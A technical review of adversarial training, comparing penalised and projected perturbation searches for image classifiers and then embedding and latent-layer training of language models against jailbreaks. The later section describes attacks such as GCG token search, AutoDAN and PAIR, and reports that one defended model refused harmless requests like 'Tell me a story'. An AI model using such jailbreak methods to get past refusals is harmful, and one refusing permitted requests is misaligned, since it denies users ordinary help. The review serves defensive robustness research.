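Bai and colleagues avoid λ altogether, because a fixed λ may not suit the budget that the trainer has in mind. They use the first-order analysis from their 2023 paper to divide a chosen budget among the images. Let g be the image gradient and let Υ be the root-mean-square of ‖g‖₁ over the training set. With L∞ distance and a root-mean-square budget of ε, the best small perturbation is

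δ = ε · sign(g) · ‖g‖₁ / Υ

If two images have ‖g‖₁ equal to 1 and 3, then Υ is about 2.24. With a budget of 8/255, the first image moves by about 3.6/255 and the second by 10.7/255. On a linear loss, a squared L∞ penalty with λ = Υ/(2ε) would give the same perturbations. Recomputing Υ therefore has the same effect as resetting a shared multiplier whenever the model changes, so that the adversary always uses the intended budget.

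Their attack, W-PGD, takes 20 steps of this form and still projects, but onto the set of distributions within the budget. In principle, both Υ and the projection depend on the entire training set, but Bai and colleagues estimate Υ from a random tenth of the training images before each batch. They give each batch a budget in proportion to its own root-mean-square gradient and project within the batch. Estimating Υ alone requires computing gradients for about 4,000 images per batch of 512, or nearly eight extra forward-backward passes per training image.

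They used this attack to fine-tune five RobustBench models on the original CIFAR-10 images for up to 20 epochs, with the TRADES objective. The attacks in the table take 20 steps with a budget of 8/255, which is either the same radius for every image or shared across the test set. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Original training | Clean | Fixed radius | Shared budget |
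|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra data, 100 epochs | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Data filtering, no extra data, 115 epochs | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra real images, 400 epochs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

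All five models became more robust to the shared-budget attack, which they had just trained on. Against the fixed-radius attack, the first two improved by 2 to 3 points and the other three lost 1.4 to 3 points. Bai and colleagues attribute the losses to fine-tuning those three models on the original images alone after they had learned from much larger datasets.

The two improvements under a fixed radius are not good evidence that sharing the budget helps. Bai and colleagues did not train a control model for the same extra epochs with ordinary projected ascent, so the additional training alone may have raised the scores. They also did not use AutoAttack. For the five original models, the AutoAttack results on RobustBench are 2.8 to 4.0 points below the fixed-radius figures in the table, so the 20-step attack overestimates robustness by about as much as fine-tuning appeared to improve it.

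W-PGD may also be a weak test of robustness to a shared budget. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) tested a CIFAR-100 network that had 24.6% accuracy when W-PGD was run on it directly. A distributional attack built on the same search reduced the network's accuracy to 14.8%.

### A fixed multiplier with a better search

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, return to a fixed λ. They set it lower than WRM's guarantee requires because they consider the required value impractical for deep networks. Even for first derivatives, loose upper bounds on standard networks such as AlexNet are on the order of a million, and curvature is usually harder to bound.

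To detect some of the poor local maxima that can trap the search at such a low λ, they compare images with each other. Suppose two perturbed images of the same class would have a smaller total squared distance if they traded originals. Trading would leave the total loss unchanged and reduce the penalty, so the adversary can't have found the best solution. They use this idea in two methods, neither of which projects onto a ball:

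- Multi-start particle ascent, or MPA, alternates between gradient steps on the penalised objective and a reassignment. In the reassignment, each image takes whichever perturbed image in the batch gives it the highest penalised objective.
- ICNN-DRO trains a second network to turn each image into its perturbed version. The architecture makes this map the gradient of a convex function, which rules out wasteful assignments. The adversary's gradient steps change the weights of the second network.

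The CIFAR-10 comparison includes projected training and plain gradient ascent with a fixed multiplier λ, which is the same search WRM uses but with a lower λ. The test perturbations are limited to an L2 radius of 0.5.

| Training method | Clean | Projected attack | AutoAttack | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected ascent | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Fixed λ, plain ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
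| MPA | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

The first two rows come closest to a direct comparison of the two basic methods. Their clean accuracy is almost equal, but training with a fixed multiplier was 1.4 points less robust than projected training and took twice as long. MPA and ICNN-DRO were 4.2 and 7.5 points more robust than projected training, but took five to six times as long.

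All these scores are low for the threat model. An older RobustBench table lists a ResNet-18 from 2020, trained without extra data, with 88.67% clean accuracy and 67.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. Its robust accuracy is 17 points above the projected baseline and 10 points above ICNN-DRO. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they did not aim for a state-of-the-art training pipeline and expect their methods to combine with other improvements, but an improvement on a weak baseline may shrink or disappear on a strong one.

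The proposed explanation for the gain also seems doubtful at this radius. Trading originals can reduce the total squared distance only if the two originals are closer than the combined length of their perturbations. For perturbations of length 0.5, the originals must be less than 1 apart, which means a root-mean-square difference of less than 5 steps out of 255 per colour value. Two different photographs are rarely that similar. Switching an image to another's perturbed version could still raise the loss, but the distance penalty would usually be much larger.

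Their measurements agree with this. For plain ascent, the average squared distance lost to wasteful assignments was about 0.0008, compared with 0.25 for the squared length of a perturbation of length 0.5. They prove that MPA approaches the global maximum for any λ as the batch grows, but a batch of practical size covers very little of a 3,072-dimensional space. MPA also repeats its gradient ascent over several rounds, and this longer search may explain some of its advantage.

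### A separate radius for each image

A trainer can also keep the constraint and vary the radius between images. According to *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, which reduces accuracy, and needlessly small for others. The method gives each training image its own radius, chosen so that the class stays the same throughout the ball. It aims to improve clean accuracy at a given level of robustness, and the paper reports a better trade-off between the two than standard adversarial training.

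*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets the perturbation radius for each image to its margin, which is the distance from the image to the model's decision boundary, or the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted label. Minimising the loss at the nearest point on the boundary pushes the boundary away from the image, so the radius grows as the model improves.

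Max-margin training and a shared λ can give opposite answers about which of two images should get the larger perturbation. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 on both images, and the lead falls by 1 per unit of distance on the first and by 4 on the second. The margins are then 1 and 0.25, so max-margin training gives the second image the smaller perturbation. An adversary that maximises a linear margin loss with a squared-distance penalty and λ = 2 moves the images by 0.25 and 1, which is a quarter of the distance to the boundary for the first image and four times the distance for the second. With a loss that stops rising once the model is wrong, like the one in W-PGD, the second perturbation would also be 0.25.

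An individual radius makes training easier on images that the model already finds difficult, but a standard test attacks every image at the same radius. This mismatch may be one reason why max-margin training has no clear advantage on RobustBench:

| Threat model | Model | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | Max-margin | WideResNet-28-4 | 84.36% | 41.44% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
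| L2, 0.5 | Max-margin | WideResNet-28-4 | 88.02% | 66.09% |
| L2, 0.5 | The 2020 ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 88.67% | 67.68% |

The networks differ in size and shape, so the gaps of 2 to 3 points don't prove that individual radii are harmful. Neither table includes instance-adaptive training.

### A fair comparison

An experiment to settle the question should fix the radius in advance, give each inner solver equal computation, and train the same network on the same data with the same loss for the weights, activation functions and weight averaging. The baseline trained with projected gradient ascent should reach about the accuracy that RobustBench lists for similar networks. Otherwise, a gain from Lagrangian relaxation may only reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

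A fair comparison tunes the size of the training perturbations for both methods. Bui and colleagues' control gained 0.7 points because a training radius slightly above the test radius worked better. An experimenter who tunes λ but fixes the training radius at 8/255 would credit the penalty with such a gain. The experimenter should therefore tune both λ and the radius on validation images and report the mean and spread of the perturbation sizes.

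Robust accuracy is hard to compare on its own because trainers can usually gain some by giving up clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, UDR with the MART loss had 0.9 points more robust accuracy than projected MART but 1.8 points less clean accuracy. Changing the trade-off weight in projected MART might have had a similar effect. A fairer test would run each method at several trade-off weights and compare their robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

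Running AutoAttack on all 10,000 images would give a standard error of about 0.5 points per model. Several training runs per method are necessary, because gains of less than a point could come from the random seed. An additional attack designed for each model would help identify models whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. Two attacks can miss the same errors, so the gap of only 0.4 points between the projected attack and AutoAttack does not prove that ICNN-DRO's robustness is genuine, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues take it as proof.

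Training one more group of models would show whether fitting the size of the perturbation to each image improves robustness. The experimenter records how far the penalised adversary moves each image, then runs projected training with those distances as individual radii. A second run shuffles the same radii among the images, which keeps their average and spread the same. If the shuffled radii give equally robust models, fitting the radii to the images has no benefit. If the unshuffled radii do better than the shuffled ones and perform as well as the penalised method, the benefit comes from fitting the distances to the images, and projected training could provide it too.

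The experiment should also include ImageNet. Bui, Bai, Abdollahpoorrostam and their colleagues all tested their image classifiers on images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, and a larger input changes both the size of the gradients and the λ that matches a given radius.

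## Robustness to unseen attacks

Networks trained on penalised perturbations have scored higher against unseen attacks than networks trained by projection. But the experiments also changed the distance measure, the loss or the size of the perturbations, so they don't show that the penalty is responsible. When one team added a projection to its penalised search, most of the benefit against a combination of attacks disappeared.

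### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) solves the inner problem with Fast-LPA, the penalised LPIPS search that omits the final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two variants. PAT-self uses the network being trained to compute the LPIPS distance, so the distance changes as the weights change, while PAT-AlexNet uses a fixed AlexNet.

They tested both on attacks that PAT doesn't train on. Besides the usual L∞ and L2 attacks, they used StAdv, which moves pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv, which maps the colours of an image to similar ones. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under all of these attacks. The results below are for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2.

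| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected, L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Projected, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

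PAT raises union accuracy from the L∞-trained network's 1.0% to 21.9% or 27.8%, depending on the variant, but lowers L∞ accuracy by about 20 points. PAT-AlexNet also loses 15 points of clean accuracy. Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under the most damaging attack, so the L∞-trained network could not have scored above 4.8%, its result under StAdv. Much of PAT's advantage therefore comes from this one attack.

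Still, PAT-self matches a network trained on the worst of all four attacks, in a quarter of the training time. The results on ImageNet-100 are more convincing. The union there also includes an attack on the JPEG encoding of the image, and PAT-AlexNet has a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. The two have almost the same clean accuracy (75.7% and 75.3%) and the same accuracy under L2 attacks.

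Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this robustness to the LPIPS distance. L∞, L2, spatial, colour and JPEG perturbations have similar LPIPS distances, so a moderate radius covers many of them. The L2 lengths of these perturbations vary so much that an L2 ball containing them all would be too large to train on.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) object in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the other attacks are not really unseen if the LPIPS ball already contains them. They point out that the LPIPS attack was the strongest one tested and contains a large part of the other threat models. They reserve the word "unforeseen" for a threat model that strictly contains the one used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues' data partly support the objection, since nearly all the ImageNet-100 images vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks were also vulnerable to the Lagrangian Perceptual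 Attack. But the test perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.88, measured with a PAT-trained network, and PAT-self trains with a nominal radius of 0.5. Many of the test perturbations were therefore larger than those PAT-self was supposed to train on.

### What happens when PAT projects

Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of projected training at a radius of 0.5 with unprojected training at 0.4 also shows how projection affects robustness to unseen attacks. The first row is standard PAT-self.

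| Final projection | Nominal radius | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| Yes | 0.5 | 83.9% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 17.9% | 5.8% |
| No | 0.4 | 84.1% | 31.1% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

Projection cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%, close to the 4.9% that unprojected training reached at the smaller radius. Laidlaw and colleagues infer that the larger effective radius of unprojected training makes the network more robust.

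The drop comes mostly from StAdv. Accuracy under L∞ and L2 attacks rose with projection, as one would expect if training with smaller perturbations defends better against those attacks. The average over all four attacks fell by only about 4 points.

Of the two weaker networks, however, the projected one is more robust to all four attacks, by 4.6 points for L∞ and 7.6 for StAdv, at nearly the same clean accuracy. So the ablation gives no reason to think that projection itself is harmful. A projected run with a radius somewhat above 0.5 would test this directly, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report one.

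Other results suggest that the size of the perturbations matters. Reducing PAT-AlexNet's training radius from 1 to 0.7 lowered its union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7% and raised its clean accuracy from 71.6% to 80.0%. Doubling the training radius in ordinary adversarial training on StAdv raised accuracy under the original attack from 53.9% to 76.1%, and the same change for ReColorAdv raised accuracy from 65.0% to 81.2%.

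Union accuracy also depends on details of the search and on which images are perturbed. Keeping λ constant in Fast-LPA reduced union accuracy from 21.9% to 8.1%, but keeping both λ and the step size constant reduced it only to 19.6%. That second version had the best average accuracy over the four attacks, 49.2% compared with 45.6% for standard PAT-self. Standard PAT perturbs only the images the network already classifies correctly, to protect clean accuracy. Perturbing all images raised union accuracy to 26.8% but cut clean accuracy to 74.5%.

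### An L2 penalty instead of LPIPS

Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that PAT owes its success more to the Lagrangian form than to LPIPS. They replace the LPIPS distance with the L2 norm and maximise

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂

where L is a margin loss. They prefer the L2 norm because it treats all pixels alike. The internal layers of a network respond mainly to the object in the picture, so an LPIPS penalty encourages the adversary to alter the background. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, the average change to a pixel of the object was 1.69 times the change to a background pixel with the L2 penalty, and 1.42 times with LPIPS.

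Their search starts from small random noise, makes five updates with rescaled gradients and never projects. The table gives the multiplier λ′ and the step size α′ at each update:

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ′ as a share of λ | 10% | 16% | 25% | 40% | 63% |
| α′ as a share of α | 100% | 63% | 40% | 25% | 16% |

The small multiplier at the start lets δ move quickly towards high loss. The later updates put more weight on shortening δ, and the smaller steps help keep the image adversarial.

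Since larger training perturbations usually reduce clean accuracy, Azizmalayeri and Rohban adjusted the perturbation size of each competing method until its clean accuracy was similar to that of their own method. For projected training on CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 1.3 for L2 and 10/255 for L∞. Of the 14 ResNet-18 models they compared, 12 had between 78% and 83% clean accuracy.

Against unseen attacks, their model averaged 55.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5.9 points more than PAT, the next best. On ImageNet-100 it averaged 40.5%, 3.2 points more than PAT. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for four of the models. Elastic warps the image, and PGD₀ changes only a few pixels. The last column gives the average L2 length of each attack's perturbations on the penalised model.

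| Attack | Projected, L∞ | Projected, L2 | PAT | L2 penalty | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 80.0% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 80.4% | – |
| *Used in training by some models* | | | | | |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | 0.3% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 2.45 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 53.4% | 45.6% | 43.2% | 48.1% | 1.56 |
| L2, 1 | 38.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 54.2% | 1.00 |
| *Unseen* | | | | | |
| ReColorAdv | 58.9% | 53.6% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 2.18 |
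| StAdv | 16.2% | 19.7% | 45.3% | 41.6% | 3.67 |
| Elastic | 34.3% | 26.7% | 34.0% | 36.8% | 7.87 |
| JPEG | 38.6% | 60.1% | 48.2% | 61.4% | 2.07 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.6% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 52.9% | 12.39 |
| Gaussian blur | 54.1% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 62.4% | 5.68 |
| PGD₀ | 47.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 63.4% | 7.87 |
| *Mean over unseen attacks* | 40.8% | 47.7% | 49.4% | 55.4% | – |

The penalised model's biggest gains over PAT are on JPEG and noise, at 13 to 14 points each. Projected L2 training is within about a point of the penalised model on both, so these gains probably come from using L2 instead of LPIPS. On ImageNet-100, over 40% of the total gain over PAT comes from random noise, which is not optimised to fool the network.

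The comparison with projected L2 training is a better test of the Lagrangian form, because both methods use the same norm. The penalised model leads by 7.7 points on average. Nearly 90% of this lead comes from ReColorAdv, StAdv and Elastic, while the gains on JPEG, noise and PGD₀ are about a point or less.

### Possible reasons for the gain

The penalised search produced perturbations with an average L2 length of 1.31 on the final model, almost the same as the radius of 1.3 used to train the projected model. A larger average perturbation therefore does not explain the penalised model's lead over L2 training. This is the paper's best evidence that something besides effective radius contributes to the lead.

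The two methods distribute that length differently. The penalised search gives longer perturbations to images that the network confidently classifies correctly, as does Fast-LPA. To test whether this matters, Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained models with projected gradient ascent, using a radius that depended on the probability given to the correct class. Images with a probability above 0.5 got the full radius and those below 0.1 got 3% of it, with two levels in between.

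Varying the radius raised the unseen average from 40.8% to 44.5% for L∞ training, but only from 47.7% to 48.6% for L2. It therefore explains little of the 7.7-point gap. The test is crude, though, because the confident images all had the same maximum radius, whereas the penalised search can go farther on some of them than on others.

Projected training also differs in that it normally maximises cross-entropy, takes more steps and doesn't shrink them on this schedule. A projected L2 search with the margin loss, five steps and the same schedule would isolate the effect of the penalty, but Azizmalayeri and Rohban don't include one.

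Their experiment with the Carlini–Wagner attack is evidence against crediting the Lagrangian form alone. That attack also weighs distance against loss, but it searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A network trained with it on three CIFAR-10 classes lost accuracy faster than the other models as the test radius grew. They attribute this to the minimal perturbations, which again suggests that perturbation size matters a great deal.

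Another concern is that most of the comparisons use ordinary multi-step attacks. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban ran AutoAttack on the penalised CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy fell from 48.1% to 38.5% under L∞ and from 54.2% to 45.0% under L2. These drops are several times larger than the two or three points typical of networks trained by projected ascent. The model remained more accurate than PAT, which fell to 33.8% and 39.2%.

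They did not run AutoAttack on the projected L2 model, whose accuracy under the ordinary L2 attack was only 2.7 points lower than the penalised model's. Laidlaw and colleagues' L2-trained network scored 47.8% under AutoAttack at the same radius, with 85.0% clean accuracy. That network was larger, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the penalised model's advantage under L2 attacks may not be real. ReColorAdv, StAdv and Elastic also rely on gradients, so stronger versions of them could reduce the model's advantage under those attacks too.

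### The envelope-theorem argument

Azizmalayeri and Rohban also offer a theoretical explanation. Let M(r) be the highest loss that any perturbation of L2 length r or less can cause. Suppose that the penalised search returns a perturbation δ* of length r, and that an unseen attack produces one of length s with loss U. The argument then runs:

1. U is at most M(s), because the unseen perturbation is itself within an L2 ball of radius s.
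2. Training on δ* keeps M(r) low, because δ* causes the highest loss of any perturbation up to its own length.
3. The slope of M at r is λ. This comes from the envelope theorem, which describes how a maximum changes as its constraint is relaxed.
4. If s is close to r, then M(s) is at most about M(r) + λ|s − r|, so U is low as well.

For example, with λ = 0.4, r = 1.3 and s = 1.5, the unseen attack could raise the loss only about 0.08 above its value at δ*.

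The bound on U by M(s) is always true. The rest depends on whether δ* is the global maximum of the penalised objective. If it is, the conclusion can be made stronger, and the envelope theorem isn't needed. No perturbation can then have a higher penalised objective than δ*, so

U − λs ≤ L(θ, x + δ*, y) − λr

and therefore

U ≤ L(θ, x + δ*, y) + λ(s − r)

This bound holds for every length s, without approximation. A fixed-radius search gives no comparable bound for perturbations longer than ε, so in theory the penalised form has an advantage against unseen attacks.

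The practical search doesn't come close to these conditions. Its multiplier changes at every update and never reaches the nominal λ, although the multiplier's schedule is the same for every image and throughout training. If the search reached a maximum at its last update, the multiplier in the bound would be 0.63λ.

There is also little reason to expect the search to converge in five updates. Because it rescales every gradient, the last update moves at least one pixel value by 0.16α even if δ is already at the maximum. If the slope of the loss is still above the multiplier when the search ends, the penalised objective at δ* is below the true maximum, and an unseen attack can exceed the bound.

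The perturbations are not similar in length either, averaging 1.31 in training and ranging from 2.07 for JPEG to 12.39 for noise in the unseen attacks. Azizmalayeri and Rohban cite the larger sizes as a sign that their tests are fair, but such large differences violate the condition in their own argument. The differences also make even the stronger bound weak. With a multiplier of 0.38, that bound allows StAdv to raise the loss by 0.9 and noise by 4.2. For a margin loss, it can therefore rule out an error under noise only if the correct class leads by more than 4.2 at δ*.

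The gain over projected L2 training is largest for StAdv, at 21.8 points. It is 15.6 points for ReColorAdv and 1.2 points for JPEG, although these two attacks have almost the same length. If similar length were the reason for the robustness, the gains for these two attacks should be the largest.

The argument also predicts that the loss rises slowly with the radius, and Azizmalayeri and Rohban's model had the lowest average slope of the seven they measured, 0.38. Among the other six, the slope was a poor predictor of robustness to unseen attacks. The L∞-trained model had the next lowest slope but the second-worst average on unseen attacks. Max-margin training had the highest slope, 1.65, but did better on these attacks than three of the other models.

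### Independent and more recent evidence

No other group seems to have published a replication. The 2023 journal version of the paper gives the same gains of 5.9% and 3.2%.

Projected training gives some robustness to unseen attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested ImageNet networks on attacks such as artificial fog, snow and elastic warping. L2 training raised the mean robustness score from 14.0 to 50.7, with gains against every attack except fog. Training on both L∞ and L2 attacks took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. A penalised method therefore has to beat a well-tuned L2 baseline to show an advantage against unseen attacks.

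Dai and colleagues analyse the network's features, the numbers its last layer uses to choose a class. They define the variation of the features as the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images. They prove that the extra loss under an unseen threat model is at most a constant times the variation across that threat model.

The trainer can't measure this for an unknown attack, so they penalise the variation across the training threat model instead, which works only to the extent that the two are related. Adding this penalty to PAT improved accuracy under LPIPS-based attacks by 21%, and adding it to ordinary adversarial training also improved robustness to unseen attacks. The penalty applies to the network's weights, not to the adversary's distance, so it works with either kind of inner search.

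*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models more broadly, with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy achieved by training specifically on that attack. Average robustness had improved, but under the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. A gain of a few points in the average over unseen attacks, like the gains above, can therefore leave a model with almost no protection against an attacker who can choose the method.

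More recent work on unseen attacks is mostly about other questions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies how architecture, pre-training and optimisation affect robustness to L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and to common image corruptions. It reports that for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data.

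*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a text classifier on a few ways of disguising spam. Against unseen disguises of the same kind, it came within 2.3 points of a classifier trained on the full range. Its robustness to other kinds of disguise, such as changes to the character encoding, was much weaker and less consistent. The paper calls this generalisation "class-bounded". This fits the LPIPS results, where robustness extended mainly to attacks that the training distance already covered.

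Some defences clean up the image before classifying it, which avoids choosing a training perturbation for the classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that its best version reaches 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under unseen L2 attacks with a radius of 1, and 65.1% under L1 attacks with a radius of 12. The L2 figure is far above the 45.0% the penalised model reached under AutoAttack at the same radius. However, purification methods often use random sampling, which can make standard attacks look weaker than they are, so the 73.6% and 45.0% figures may not be comparable.

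## Perturbing the embeddings and activations of language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so an adversary can't follow the input gradient in small steps from one text to another, as it can with pixels. Recent adversarial training for language models therefore mostly perturbs the model's embeddings or activations. These methods nearly always keep the perturbation within a fixed radius. No published defence against harmful prompts appears to replace that radius with a penalty on distance.

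### Why gradient steps fail on tokens

A language model maps each token in its fixed vocabulary to a list of numbers called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to an embedding, but a small step along it gives a vector that matches no token. An attacker who needs real text therefore has to search over strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this version of the inner maximisation a hard combinatorial problem.

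The standard search for adversarial prompts, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose token swaps, tries hundreds of them and keeps the best. R2D2, a 2024 training method, runs GCG inside the training loop. Each search takes 5 rounds, but every round evaluates about 500 candidate strings.

One way around the problem is to replace each token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (2025) does this and uses projected gradient steps to keep the probabilities non-negative and summing to 1. A mixture of tokens still isn't text, but if the goal is only to train the model, the adversary doesn't need text and can perturb the embeddings directly.

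### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful text it would normally refuse to write. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply and a refusal. The adversary adds a separate perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the request:

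maximise log P(harmful reply | x + δ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

The search takes 10 sign-gradient steps, which suit an L∞ limit better than the L2 limit used here. The limit applies to each token separately, so a longer prompt allows a larger total perturbation, with an L2 length of up to ε√n for n tokens.

Their first method, CAT, then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to minimise

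−log P(refusal | x + δ) + log P(harmful reply | x + δ) − log P(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The last term is needed because a model can satisfy the first two by refusing everything. The second term has no lower limit, so CAT uses a cut-off to stop it from dominating. The paper's other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary prompts. It trains the model to prefer the refusal more strongly than the original model does, by a set margin.

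Because the adversary and the trainer have different objectives here, the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely may not maximise the trainer's loss. Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't justify the weight update, even if the search is exact.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a hidden layer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hoped that this would expose failures for which nobody has an example input. Their adversary raises the loss on desirable text without targeting any particular harmful reply. It uses projected gradient ascent with a norm limit, and also clips the activations to the range that occurs in the current batch without an attack.

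They perturbed layer 4 of Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. On one of two datasets, this removed undesirable text with less harm to normal performance than perturbing the embeddings did. For removing planted trigger phrases, perturbing layer 4 worked better on one dataset and perturbing the embeddings worked better on the other. They did not test jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. For jailbreaks, it minimises

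−log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal))

They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, and also trained on embedding perturbations. Each layer had its own L2 limit, and the perturbations applied only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. They chose the radius by trying several values. Training against an adversary without a target gave similar robustness to most attacks, but much less to GCG and to attacks that write the start of the model's reply.

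Their formula limits ‖δ‖₂, where δ covers all the positions in a layer. Taken literally, this is one limit for the whole prompt, and the adversary could use all of it on a single token. The formula doesn't show whether the code projects each token separately.

Whether the radius applies to each token or to the whole prompt can determine whether projection has any effect. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses latent adversarial training as a baseline, with 16 steps, a step size of 0.001 and a radius of 6.0. Suppose each step changes every activation by at most 0.001, as a sign step would, and each token has 4,096 activations per layer. A token can then move by at most 0.016 × √4,096, or about 1.02. A limit of 6.0 per token would never take effect, and the step size and number of steps would determine how far the adversary can move the activations. A limit of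 6.0 on the whole prompt could take effect once the prompt reaches about 35 tokens.

### Cost compared with discrete search

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes for R2D2 and for their own methods:

| Training method | Passes per adversarial example | Weight updates | Total passes | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 2,000 | 165,632,000 | 1,567.8 s |
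| CAT | 20 | 780 | 234,000 | 3.2 s |
| CAPO | 20 | 360 | 552,960 | 3.2 s |

R2D2 needs about 128 times as many passes as CAT or CAPO to find one adversarial example. Over the full training run, it needs 299 times as many as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT. These ratios are higher partly because R2D2 made more weight updates and used batches four times as large. CAPO needs more passes than CAT because every example in its batches needs an attack, whereas most of CAT's examples are ordinary prompts.

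The practical saving is also smaller than the number of passes suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. A GPU can evaluate many of GCG's candidate strings at once, while the steps of a gradient search must run one after another.

### Robustness to real prompts

The next table compares three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. The last column gives the share of simple harmless requests the model answered.

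| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Continuous-attack training | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |

R2D2 was the most robust to GCG, the attack it trained on, but remained vulnerable to PAIR and refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". Continuous-attack training did much better on both. The comparison is inexact because R2D2 started from a base model, while the other method started from one that already followed instructions. Xhonneux and colleagues' paper also has inconsistencies. Its main text gives 40% for R2D2 under PAIR instead of 60%, and it labels the last model CAT in one place and CAPO in another.

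Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-2-7B-chat. GCG succeeded more often against the model trained with embedding perturbations than against the one trained with R2D2 (1.9% versus 0.7%), but PAIR succeeded less often (3.0% versus 6.5%). On Llama-3-8B, adding embedding and hidden-layer perturbations to ordinary refusal training cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

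Training with CAPO's loss but without an attack gave almost no robustness, so the perturbations matter. But the search can be short. On Gemma-2B, a smaller model, a single step of length ε cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, while the usual 10 steps cut it by 52.5. The single-step model lost slightly more general ability.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. They take this as a sign that training on one can reliably replace training on the other. But the p-value they give, 0.0075, is about what this correlation would give with only four models. When they removed the limit on the perturbation radius in another test, the continuous attack broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

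### Later results

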